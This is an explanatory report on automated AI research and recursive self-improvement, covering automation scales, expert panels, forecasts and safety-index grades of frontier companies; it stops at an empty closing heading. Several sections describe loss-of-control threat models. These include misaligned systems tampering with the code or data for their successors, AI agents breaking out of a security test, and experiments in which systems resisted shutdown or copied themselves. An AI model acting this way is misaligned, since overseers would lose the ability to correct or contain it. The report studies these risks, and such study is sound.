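# Risks of automated AI research and recursive self-improvement, and how they might be governed

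## What automated AI research is and how it could cause harm

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to develop AI, which involves proposing ideas, writing code, running experiments, and training and evaluating models. People did nearly all of this work until about 2023. By late 2026, AI systems write most of the code at the leading companies and run many of the experiments, and several of those companies aim to automate the rest. This concerns researchers and governments because a better AI system can help build the next one sooner, and this cycle could speed up AI progress until people can no longer follow or correct it.

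### Building a frontier model

A frontier model is an AI system at or near the highest level of capability, and a company that builds one is a frontier developer. Development starts with an idea, such as a researcher's suspicion that a different mix of training data would make a model better at mathematics. Someone writes code to test the idea, usually on a small model, because a full training run can take three months or more. If the small experiments go well, the team has to judge whether the gain will hold at full scale. The changes that pass go into the full training run, which engineers monitor for hardware faults and erratic behaviour. The next step is evaluation, which tests what the model can do and whether it does anything dangerous. The last step is deployment, when the company's own staff or its customers start using the model.

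Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), an essay from the company that makes the Claude models, divides AI development into engineering and research. Engineering covers the code, the infrastructure and the supervision of training. Research means choosing experiments, interpreting the results and deciding what to try next. The company says Claude can find its own method for solving a vaguely stated engineering problem, and can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. People are still better at choosing goals, which includes judging which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach.

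A sceptic can say that judgment is the scarce ingredient in research, and that an AI system without it is only a capable assistant. Anthropic replies that breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the network design behind current frontier models, come years apart. It says most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude does this work well. If that is right, automation can speed up research long before AI systems have good judgment, though people would still have to direct the research.

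### Good's argument and the terms in use now

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. *What "RSI" means* (Scribner, 2026), a news explainer, quotes Good's conclusion that the ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", so long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

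The argument requires a machine that surpasses people at everything, and it leaves the speed of the process open. Each generation might be harder to design than the last, which would make the improvements shrink. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (R&D is research and development), Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), a group that includes university researchers and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, require only AI systems that are good at AI research. They think this work may be automated before most other work because it happens almost entirely on computers, it has many clear measures of success, and the companies hold plenty of data on how their own staff do it. They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Whether improvements would shrink or compound can then be studied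 with economic models and data.

Recursive self-improvement is a cycle in which AI systems design and build better successors, which do the same in turn. Writers differ on how much of the cycle must be automated before the term applies. In its June 2026 essay, Anthropic reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and adds, "We are not there yet". Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. He called this recursive self-improvement and said that it "is starting to happen" across the industry.

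The two statements are compatible because one describes an end state and the other a process that may lead to it. Scribner, writing in the same month as Amodei, reported that full recursive self-improvement, which runs without human involvement, had not arrived. Even full automation does not guarantee an explosion. AI systems could do all the research while progress held steady, if new ideas became harder to find as fast as the automated workforce grew.

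### A scale of automation

AI research can be automated to different degrees, from AI systems that help researchers to systems that work alone. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, proposes a way to measure this in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Denain, Kwon and Ho. O\*NET is a database that breaks about 1,000 jobs in the American economy into tasks, but its descriptions are too broad to track AI research. Epoch AI instead lists more than sixty tasks at a frontier developer, grouped into six categories. Envisioning's glossary entry *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) gives these as decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. Each task gets a rating from 0 to 5 for how far current AI systems automate it.

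The table gives an example at each of the six levels for one kind of work in the "run" category, watching and repairing a training run. The examples are illustrations, not Epoch AI's own ratings.

| Level | Role of the AI system | Illustration: a training run keeps crashing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | An engineer reads the logs and finds the fault alone. |
| 1 | Marginal: handy for looking things up | The engineer asks a chatbot what an error message means, then does the rest. |
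| 2 | Assists: speeds up parts of the task | The AI system writes a script that flags odd readings. The engineer checks the script and makes the diagnosis. |
| 3 | Collaborates: does large pieces under close direction | The AI system tests each cause that the engineer suggests. The engineer decides which explanation to believe. |
| 4 | Leads: does most of the task from a general request | Told only to find out why the run crashes, the AI system isolates the cause and prepares a repair. The engineer approves it. |
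| 5 | Autonomous: little or no human involvement | The AI system notices the crash, repairs the run and restarts it overnight. |

Something close to level 4 has already happened. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computing cluster, and in about two hours Claude found the debugging setting that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix. The same work would have taken a person two to three days. Anthropic has since rated its own research work on Epoch AI's scale. As of August 2026, Claude led about a quarter of that work and did none of the measured work fully autonomously, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

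*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that the definition of "Leads" requires a person to supervise, correct and approve the work, but not to understand it. Epoch AI acknowledges other limits of the scale. The ratings are subjective, and they cover tasks that people do now. AI systems may not need to write summary memos for one another, and they might make progress by methods that look nothing like those of a human laboratory. An explosion could also begin well before every task reached level 5, because partial automation already speeds up the work. A rising average score suggests that automation is advancing, but nobody knows which score would mark the start of an explosion.

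### Software, hardware and use inside the company

AI systems can help improve AI through better hardware or better software, but software improvements feed back into AI research much faster. A better chip design has no effect until the chips are manufactured and installed in data centres, which typically takes years. Researchers can use a better training method, or a cheaper way to run a model, in the next round of research almost immediately. Chan and colleagues therefore concentrate on a "software intelligence explosion", in which better algorithms, data and code drive the acceleration while the amount of computing hardware stays roughly fixed.

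A fixed stock of hardware could still support a very large AI workforce. The same paper estimates OpenAI's capacity at around 10 trillion tokens a day, a token being a word or a fragment of one. A model generates about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours. Dividing the two gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that frontier developers now employ. The paper allows for this figure to be about ten times too high or too low. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI systems would cost no more to run than today's systems. It also doesn't measure how much the researchers would accomplish, since they might duplicate one another's work or have to wait for the chips they need to run experiments.

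This loop closes inside the company, which makes internal deployment, a company's use of an AI system within its own operations, especially important. Developers usually put a new model to work in-house before they release it. Bodkin and colleagues give Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as examples, and note that rules that apply only from public release do not cover this use. Before any customer or regulator has seen a model, it can help build its successor. Even outsiders invited to evaluate this work can tell the public little. Anthropic gave the evaluation group METR extensive access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster.

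### Routes to harm

Chan and colleagues describe three ways in which an intelligence explosion could make advanced AI more dangerous: society's defences fall behind, people lose oversight of AI development, or one company or state escapes the checks on its power.

Defences fall behind when AI speeds up a threat more than the remedy. Suppose AI makes it equally quick to design a virus and a vaccine. The virus can spread unaided, but people still have to manufacture, ship and administer the vaccine, and AI speeds up those steps much less. As design gets faster, this difference matters more, and governments have less time to agree not to develop certain capabilities. Repairs can also fall behind in computer security, although defenders should do better there because attack and repair both happen in software. When Anthropic used a Claude model to search important software for flaws, the model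 found more than ten thousand serious ones within weeks, and patching them became the bottleneck.

Oversight can fail even without an intelligence explosion, as AI systems take over one step of research after another. A person who writes the code and runs the experiment has many chances to notice something odd. Once an AI system does both, people lose those chances and, in time, the skill to use them. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They argue that the volume of AI output will overwhelm reviewers long before AI systems write anything that an expert could not understand. One researcher's remark is weak evidence about a whole company, and good data are scarce. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that the existing data are mainly scores on capability tests, which may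 not show whether oversight is keeping pace.

A company can use AI systems to check other AI systems, but nobody has found a reliable way to do it. If one of the systems doing the research is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend, it could tamper with the data or code used to build its successor. The successor could pass the fault on, with fewer people at each stage in a position to notice. Even if someone detects the flaw, removing it from a finished model means training the model again. A misaligned system could also break out of the environment meant to contain it, as a group of OpenAI's agents did in 2026 during a security test. These failures could lead to loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside human control with no clear way to regain it. Chan and colleagues say the possible results include, at the extreme, human extinction.

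Automated AI research could also concentrate power dangerously. Courts, legislatures, competing companies and rival states can restrain one another only while none of them is vastly better than the rest at planning and carrying out its plans. If a state with a modest lead in cyber operations goes through an intelligence explosion first, its AI systems might find and exploit weaknesses faster than any rival could repair them, making its lead decisive. A rival that expects this has a reason to threaten or attack early. Within a country, anyone who wants to seize power has historically needed the cooperation of many officials and soldiers, but fewer of them need to agree if the government has automated its key functions.

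However, AI capabilities spread. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate by Edwards and Emberson that openly available models trail the best closed ones by four months. At the present pace, such a short delay limits anyone's advantage. During an intelligence explosion, four months could bring as much progress as years do now, so the same delay would limit that advantage much less.

How serious all these dangers are depends on how general the new abilities are and how quickly they affect the world outside computers. AI systems may become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before they are superhuman at everything, which would give society more time. AI systems could also speed up safety research. Scribner reports that some critics see the current milestones as a product of automated coding, not a sign of impending doom.

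### Benefits of faster progress

The same acceleration could also bring benefits years or decades sooner. Chan and colleagues mention medical cures and new technologies such as atom-by-atom manufacturing. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he says the timing matters to him personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Delaying AI progress could mean that more people die of diseases it would have helped cure. Faster progress might also improve safety, since Anthropic considers it possible that well-aligned AI systems would solve alignment problems that people have so far been unable to solve.

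These benefits would arrive more slowly than the research behind them. Anthropic concedes that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use. Trials and manufacturing would also delay a new cure, much as they would delay a vaccine against an engineered virus. An intelligence explosion could deliver software quickly, including both cyberattacks and the tools to stop them.

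## What expert panels and surveys conclude

Three international expert groups published assessments of AI in 2026 that discuss the automation of AI research. They agree that this automation has begun and could accelerate AI progress, but none estimates how likely a dramatic acceleration is. Individual researchers and forecasters have been more specific, but their answers differ widely, partly because they mean different things by "intelligence explosion".

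### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park set up a regular scientific assessment of advanced AI. Its second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), appeared in February. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, led a writing team of more than 30 people. Outside specialists reviewed early drafts. A later draft went to experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, and to senior researchers, companies and civil society groups. The writers decided which comments to adopt, and Bengio has final responsibility for the report. Governments that nominated reviewers did not necessarily endorse the text.

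Bengio and colleagues think AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or level off, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically, for example if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, worked with them to turn this range into four scenarios. They consider all four plausible and give no probabilities.

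| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | What would lead there |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly do tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with much human support | Current methods hit fundamental limits, or investment drops sharply |
| Progress slows | Useful assistants that cannot robustly learn new skills | Larger systems bring smaller gains, while hardware, data and energy run short |
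| Progress continues | Expert collaborators that can finish many month-long digital tasks under high-level direction | Compute and data keep growing, and new algorithms overcome present weaknesses |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks and pursue broad goals on their own | Continued scaling, major algorithmic breakthroughs and growing contributions from AI coding assistants |

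AI's help in building AI is only one of several causes of rapid progress in the fastest scenario. Progress in 2026 has already made the stalling scenario, which assumes that gains stop after 2025, less credible.

In the safety report, Bengio and colleagues conclude that there is "minimal empirical understanding" of what happens when AI automates its own development. They do not know how much human oversight the process would need, or whether slow, large-scale experiments would hold it back. Their evidence was mixed. On one test of research engineering, AI agents did better than people at two-hour tasks but worse at eight-hour ones. Such tests also leave out much of what slows real research, including vague goals and the long wait to learn whether a new algorithm has improved a model.

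The test results were soon out of date. By September, Chan and colleagues reported that the best AI systems complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days. But they still had no direct evidence on how much long training runs would limit the pace, and no data on which research tasks would be hard to automate.

### The Singapore Consensus

Bengio also sits on the steering committee of the *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026). More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to it at a conference in Singapore in May. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, of the Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, and of several governments' AI safety institutes. The organisers circulated a draft, took several rounds of written and in-person comments, and tried to keep the points that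 drew broad agreement.

The participants agreed on a list of research problems. Their agreement is weak evidence of how probable they think an intelligence explosion is, because people can want better ways to detect a danger whether they think it is remote or close. It does show that staff of competing companies in rival countries regard the oversight of automated AI development as a real and unsolved problem.

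Frontier developers increasingly use AI systems to oversee other AI systems, including in safety tests, and the people in charge may struggle to understand or verify this oversight. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues therefore ask for ways to check that the supervising systems are trustworthy. They also want metrics for the automation of AI research and secure ways to inform outside authorities of internal deployments that cross regulatory thresholds.

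In a section on loss of control, the contributors count skill at AI research among the abilities that could help a system escape control, along with evading oversight, persuading people, acquiring money and computing resources, and carrying out cyberattacks. Citing the International AI Safety Report, they judge that evidence of these abilities is growing but that current systems are not capable enough to cause a loss of control. In experiments, AI systems have resisted shutdown or copied themselves, but the contributors do not treat these demonstrations of individual abilities as proof that today's systems could combine them. They call the assessment of this risk "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science".

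People could lose control of AI systems even if no system rebels. Someone could deliberately release a highly autonomous agent, or people could gradually hand over decisions until AI systems held most of the economic and political influence. Warning signs of a gradual handover would be hard to spot, because each step may look reasonable to the people who take it.

### The United Nations panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly created in August 2025, published a preliminary report in July 2026. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and come from every region, including two each from the United States and China and one from Russia. The report represents "a broad consensus", so no member has to endorse every point. The panel's mandate excludes military uses of AI, so the report does not cover whether a state might use automated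 research to gain a military lead.

The panel gives automated AI research only a few paragraphs in a report that also covers health, schools and farming. It observes that AI systems increasingly contribute to AI research, and treats published test results as "a floor, not a ceiling", since models have improved after the tests. It cites reports that developers use AI to generate 75% of their new code. This creates a feedback loop, which "some forecasters" expect to accelerate progress. The panel itself adds that acceleration would make loss of control more likely, because people would find it harder to control systems that might eventually outsmart them.

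The panel is less guarded in its chapter on the science of AI, which describes the field as advancing towards "ultimately, self-improving systems" and lists self-improving agents and exponential acceleration as long-term developments. It gives no date or probability for either, and little argument. The panel also names seven areas in which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including productivity, jobs and the environment. The research feedback loop is not on the list, but its omission does not imply confidence, since the panel offers the list only as examples and the safety report had identified this gap in knowledge five months earlier.

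The panel's two chairs state the risks more strongly than its report does. When the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) announced the report, co-chair Bengio said science cannot guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. His co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, said the risks to societies, to security and "to our species" were too high. These are the chairs' own judgements, which the other 38 members did not sign.

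The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI returned to loss of control in September, after OpenAI's agents had broken out of a security test. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release for the panel's brief on the incident, Bengio says that three conditions researchers had long warned about were now present in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. The panel still declines to predict a severe loss of control, but it does not take the uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will stay controllable.

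The agreement among the three groups is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked separately. Bengio chairs or helps lead all three. The Singapore contributors drew many of their research proposals from the International AI Safety Report, and the UN panel cites that report repeatedly. Two of the safety report's senior advisers, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, are also members of the UN panel.

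### A joint statement from universities and companies

Chan and colleagues go further than any of the panels. Their September 2026 paper can be read as an expert statement as well as an analysis. Its 22 authors include Bengio and other prominent academics, such as Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and Andrew Barto of the University of Massachusetts Amherst. They also include OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Jack Clark of Anthropic, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, and the economist Anton Korinek, who has posts at both the University of Virginia and Anthropic.

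Chan and colleagues judge that AI systems are on track to automate most AI research and development within a few years, and possibly all of it. They say that this "might soon" trigger an intelligence explosion, which could be the most consequential technological development in history. They describe the evidence as preliminary, sometimes mixed and in places indirect, and they give no probability. They advise governments to prepare urgently because the stakes are large, and this advice would hold even if an explosion were fairly unlikely.

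Pachocki and Clark can see results that their companies do not publish, so their signatures are some evidence for the paper's view. However, their companies are trying to automate research and benefit when investors believe they are close. Still, the paper calls for compulsory reporting and for ways to constrain the companies, which would be unlikely in a purely promotional document. A larger limitation is that people who disagree with a joint paper do not sign it, so the signatures show that well-informed researchers hold this view, but not how many of their colleagues share it.

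### Interviews with 25 researchers

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, give a better idea of the range of opinion. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who accepted, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier developers and four had done so before. Nine were academics, from doctoral students to professors, and the other five came from other companies or nonprofits. The interviewers asked how AI might come to automate AI research, what could stand in the way, who would get to use such systems, and which dangers and remedies mattered most.

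Twenty of the 25 participants placed automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, raised in 18 interviews, was that it would amplify every other danger. In 17 interviews, participants worried that society would adapt too slowly. Concentration of power came up in six, as did the fear that people would lose their jobs or relevance.

Yet 16 of the interviews also contain technical doubts about explosive growth. Since there were only 25 participants, at least 11 must have both called the risk severe and voiced such doubts. These views are compatible, because a person can think explosive growth improbable and still rank it among the worst dangers.

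Researchers at frontier developers mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvement, while academics more often expected obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough would remove. Company researchers attributed the difference to having watched earlier objections fail one after another. Their managers also encouraged them to discuss what might come next. Academics said that in their culture, criticism earns respect and talking about an intelligence explosion can make someone look like a crank.

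Both groups have incentives that could distort their judgement. Some participants noted that people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to leave academia for a frontier developer, so working there may only confirm their existing views. Others pointed out that companies have to impress investors. Academics may see less of the newest systems, and that gap could widen. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear view, ten thought companies would keep AI systems capable of advanced research for internal use, four expected a public release, and the rest thought it would depend on the company or on government intervention.

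The interview figures from Field and colleagues have limitations. The team recruited ten participants through personal networks and recommendations, including contacts from an AI safety training programme, which may have favoured people who already worried about the subject. It found others through searches for papers on recursive self-improvement or through workshops on related topics. One author alone devised the themes, and the team used Claude to sort participants into some of the categories. Field and colleagues do not claim to show a consensus among AI researchers in general. The interviews are also more than a year old and predate most of the automation that companies reported in 2026.

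The participants were divided over "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments. One forecaster said that a precise limit, such as a test score, gradually stops matching the danger it is meant to mark, while a vague one is hard to enforce. Almost all participants favoured more transparency, including some who rejected fixed limits because they expected such limits to look silly in hindsight.

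### Forecasts with numbers and dates

Few experts have put a number on the acceleration. In a pilot study in August 2025, METR asked participants to estimate the chance that, at some point in the next few years, AI would advance as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, gives the median answers as 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record of predicting events in many fields.

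The forecasters' estimate rose to 18% when they were asked to assume that AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects. This may be the most revealing of the three figures, because the forecasters still thought a threefold acceleration improbable even after granting AI systems much of the skill that an intelligence explosion requires. They evidently expected something other than research skill to limit the pace.

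A tripling is also modest compared with the scenario Chan and colleagues have in mind, where years of progress take months or less. Anyone who gives a tripling a 20% probability should give that scenario a lower one over the same period. But the pilot predates the events of 2026, and forecasters might answer differently now.

Most forecasts that give dates are about what AI systems will be able to do, and most of them extend a trend. Chan and colleagues tentatively extrapolate that AI systems will be able to carry out months-long AI research projects by the middle of 2028. A scientist at a frontier developer told Field and colleagues that, if the trend in time horizons (the length of tasks that systems can complete) was real, "you can put it on a calendar". At the time, systems could handle software tasks of one to two hours, and the scientist guessed that five more doublings would bring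 them to 40 hours. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a doubling time of four to seven months. At that rate, systems would reach 40 hours between spring 2027 and late summer 2028.

Such dates depend on the trend continuing. They are also only estimates of when AI systems could do long research projects, and the superforecasters doubted that such systems would make AI progress several times faster.

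### The case against an explosion

The best argument for doubt in the interviews is that AI may struggle to recognise good research ideas. Fifteen participants, including optimists, distinguished carrying out research from deciding what to research, and many thought the second would be harder to automate. One doctoral student argued that most research ideas are mediocre, a few are very valuable, and even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell them apart in advance. AI models tend to learn what is typical in their training data, while the valuable ideas are exceptions. Two other participants added that AI systems generate ideas easily and that the bottleneck is recognising the good ones.

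If they are right, a very large automated workforce could produce many ordinary proposals and still need experiments to find the few that work. Experiments need compute, which participants named as a possible limit in 11 interviews. If compute is the limit, adding more automated researchers would mostly leave more experiments waiting for chips.

Some evidence counts against this argument. Chan and colleagues cite research in which AI systems were sometimes better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed. But choosing among proposals that people have already written is easier than recognising a new paradigm, and the student doubted that anyone could recognise one in advance. Whether this matters depends on how much progress comes from rare breakthroughs. Anthropic thinks most of it comes from routine scaling and repair.

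A different objection is that "self-improvement" is a misleading name for what is happening. One company researcher rejected the "all or nothing view" in which somebody one day switches on a self-improving machine, and compared automated research to an increase in the supply of labour. An interviewee also pointed out that the boundary of what counts as self-improvement is blurred, since even a compiler, which turns code into instructions for a chip, can make AI systems run better. The "self" is also hard to identify, because the thing that improves at present is a company, with its staff, chips, revenue and models, and companies have always used their products to make better ones.

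Chan and colleagues accept part of this objection. Better chips have long powered the tools that engineers use to design the next chips, and no explosion has followed. They argue that AI may be different because of the share of the work it does. A chip design tool helps with some steps and leaves the rest to people, whereas AI systems are taking over more of the steps, so each improvement speeds up a larger part of the process. The objection is therefore strong against the idea of a lone machine rewriting itself, but much weaker against the claim that a company could speed up sharply as people do less of its work.

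### Where the experts part

Hardly anyone in these sources calls recursive self-improvement impossible, and only two of the 25 interviewees clearly dismissed the idea. There is also wide agreement that a very fast acceleration would be dangerous, although one company researcher thought that automating AI research might turn out to be "not that big of a deal".

The main dispute is about how much faster AI would progress once AI systems did most of the research. People who expect an intelligence explosion think that more and better automated researchers would overcome obstacles such as scarce compute, slow experiments and a shortage of good ideas. Doubters expect one or more of these to offset most of the extra effort. This explains much of the disagreement over how likely an explosion is, since a person who expects only a modest gain from automation will also think an explosion unlikely. Better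 tests of AI systems' research skills cannot settle the dispute alone, because both sides can accept that those skills will keep improving.

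## How safety indices grade the companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades, among other things, how prepared the companies automating AI research are for an intelligence explosion. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, publishes the index about twice a year. In the Summer 2026 edition, released in July, no company earned more than a C+. Every company's lowest or joint-lowest grade was for existential safety, meaning its readiness for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.

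### How the AI Safety Index works

The index covers nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI; the Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai; and Mistral of France. Up to 3 June 2026, the institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators from company documents, research papers, test results and news reports. They also sent each company a survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai returned.

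The indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Seven outside reviewers, mostly professors of machine learning or specialists in AI governance, gave each company a letter grade in each domain. They graded against written standards and did not rank the companies against one another. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator, and not every reviewer graded every domain.

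The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domains, so existential safety makes up only a sixth of the overall score. The institute used the American scale, where an A is worth 4 points, a B 3 and an F 0. A company with an F in existential safety and a B in the other five domains would still average 2.5, which is a C+.

The table also shows the overall results from the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), known as Winter 2025. The three domain grades are from Summer 2026.

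| Company | Overall, Winter 2025 | Overall, Summer 2026 | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) | F | D- | F |
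| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

The Summer report gives OpenAI a C in the scorecard but a C+ in the text. The C fits the institute's scale, on which a C+ is worth 2.3 points and OpenAI scored 2.28. According to the text, no company exceeds a C- in existential safety. That is true but makes the grades sound better than they are, since the highest in the table is a D+.

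### Tests of research ability

Few of the 37 indicators deal directly with automated AI research. One covers tests for dangerous capabilities, including the risk of recursive self-improvement. Four companies had published such tests of their flagship models, and all four judged the risk below their level of serious concern.

Anthropic found no sustained doubling in how fast its models were improving. The official in charge of its safety framework judged that Claude Opus 4.7 was not close to replacing the company's research staff. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on problems from its own laboratories, including 41 real bugs in research experiments and 20 obstacles that had each delayed senior staff by at least a day. The model did only modestly better than its predecessor. Google DeepMind ran Gemini 3.1 Pro on five of the seven tasks in a public test of research engineering. Meta concluded that its model,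 Muse Spark, could not sustain the long, creative work that might speed up AI development beyond the company's ability to evaluate it.

These conclusions depend partly on the companies' own judgement. The Future of Life Institute found no sign that any of the nine companies had asked independent experts to check its internal evaluations. Some let outsiders run separate tests before release, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind gave no tester more than three weeks of continuous access.

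The other five companies published no results on research automation, although one of them, xAI, did report tests of biological knowledge, hacking and deception. One reviewer wrote that xAI's assessment had "gaping holes", and the institute recommended that the company add tests of AI research ability.

The indicator covers only models released to the public, because companies disclose too little about the ones they use in-house. Anthropic was graded on Claude Opus 4.7, which the company said was less capable than Mythos Preview, a model its staff were already using.

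### Questions about internal deployment

The institute asked three survey questions about this gap: whether outside testers had finished before many teams at the company began using a model, how much safety testing the company required before that broad internal use, and which safeguards applied during it.

OpenAI answered that external testing finished only after broad internal deployment. In its next answer, it explained that deploying a model internally is itself a risk if the model is highly skilled at hacking, because that skill could help a misaligned model copy itself out of the company or sabotage research. OpenAI had put GPT-5.5 in that category. By the company's own reasoning, then, something could have gone wrong before outsiders finished their tests.

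However, OpenAI had run its own tests and reported no evidence that GPT-5.5 had the misaligned tendencies or the long-range autonomy needed for such sabotage. The company also uses an AI monitor that reads the full record of its standard internal coding agents, including their written reasoning, and alerts staff when an agent's actions appear to conflict with what the user wanted or with company rules.

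The institute states in its main text that only OpenAI disclosed the order of testing and internal use, but its appendix also gives an order for Meta, whose external tests finished before broad internal deployment. Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not specify an order, and Z.ai had commissioned no external tests before release.

Anthropic has promised to reach an "eyes on everything" state, in which it keeps logs of all critical AI development and uses AI systems to search them for threats. But stricter controls, such as compartmentalising work inside the company, appear in its framework only as recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic also expects AI systems to do much of the analysis behind its risk assessments, and acknowledges that systems skilled at deception could undermine those assessments. Google DeepMind says it will add safeguards if it judges the remaining risk from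 internal use unacceptable. Meta says it will regularly assess that risk and send authorities a summary where appropriate.

The institute found no public monitoring plan at the other five companies. Yet Z.ai reported in the survey that it logs all internal use, analyses it for abnormal activity and monitors suspicious outputs in real time. If that is accurate, Z.ai has safeguards that do not appear in its public documents. The survey answer alone does not show how well they work.

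### Existential safety, the weakest domain

The existential safety grade covers a company's strategy for controlling very advanced AI, its internal monitoring, its safety research and its support for outside researchers. Under the written standards, a D means vague or incomplete plans, and an F means no credible strategy.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored above the rest mainly because of their research. The institute counted 46 relevant safety publications from Anthropic since 2023, 40 from Google DeepMind and 28 from OpenAI. It counted nine from Meta, four from Alibaba Cloud and none from the others. But the reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" at any of the top three companies. None of the nine companies has published a numerical limit on the risk that its control or alignment methods fail.

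The companies see this differently. In the survey, OpenAI and Meta said they had published a plan for keeping highly advanced AI controllable, safe and beneficial, while Anthropic and Z.ai said they had one internally. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a plan. OpenAI pointed to a document that sets out principles, such as keeping humans in control and using several layers of defence. The reviewers wanted detailed methods likely to work and clear conditions under which the company would stop development. A company could sincerely follow OpenAI's principles and still not know how to control a system far more capable than its staff.

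Several reviewers accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing towards recursive self-improvement" and so risking an irreversible loss of control. Individual grades are confidential, so readers cannot tell how many of the seven reviewers share this view. David Krueger of the University of Montreal, a reviewer who also co-wrote the interview study of 25 researchers, evidently does. In a signed comment on the Future of Life Institute's web page for the index, he calls the lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous", though he welcomes the chief executives' recent talk of a coordinated pause.

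The institute's summary is harsher than its detailed findings in one respect. The summary says panellists judged efforts by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta "entirely inadequate". In the detailed findings, one reviewer uses the phrase, calling Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate".

### Changes since Winter 2025

The Future of Life Institute published the Winter edition in December 2025, covering eight companies and 35 indicators with evidence up to 8 November. The best existential safety grade was a D, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all received. Anthropic and OpenAI have since risen to a D+, but Anthropic and Meta weakened their pledges to pause development between the two editions.

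Small movements like these may not reflect any change at the companies. Two of the eight Winter reviewers left before the Summer edition, and one new reviewer joined. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C because its score dropped by 0.03 points. One reviewer could have caused that drop by marking OpenAI slightly more than one letter grade lower in a single domain, assuming all seven reviewers graded it. The two new indicators, on safety incidents and military use, may also have shifted the overall scores, although neither is about automated research.

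xAI's score fell from 1.17 to 0.65, which is too large a drop to explain this way. Part of the drop may be due to the company not answering the Summer survey, after it had answered the Winter one. Its grade for information sharing, a domain that counts participation in the survey, fell by a full letter.

### SaferAI's ratings

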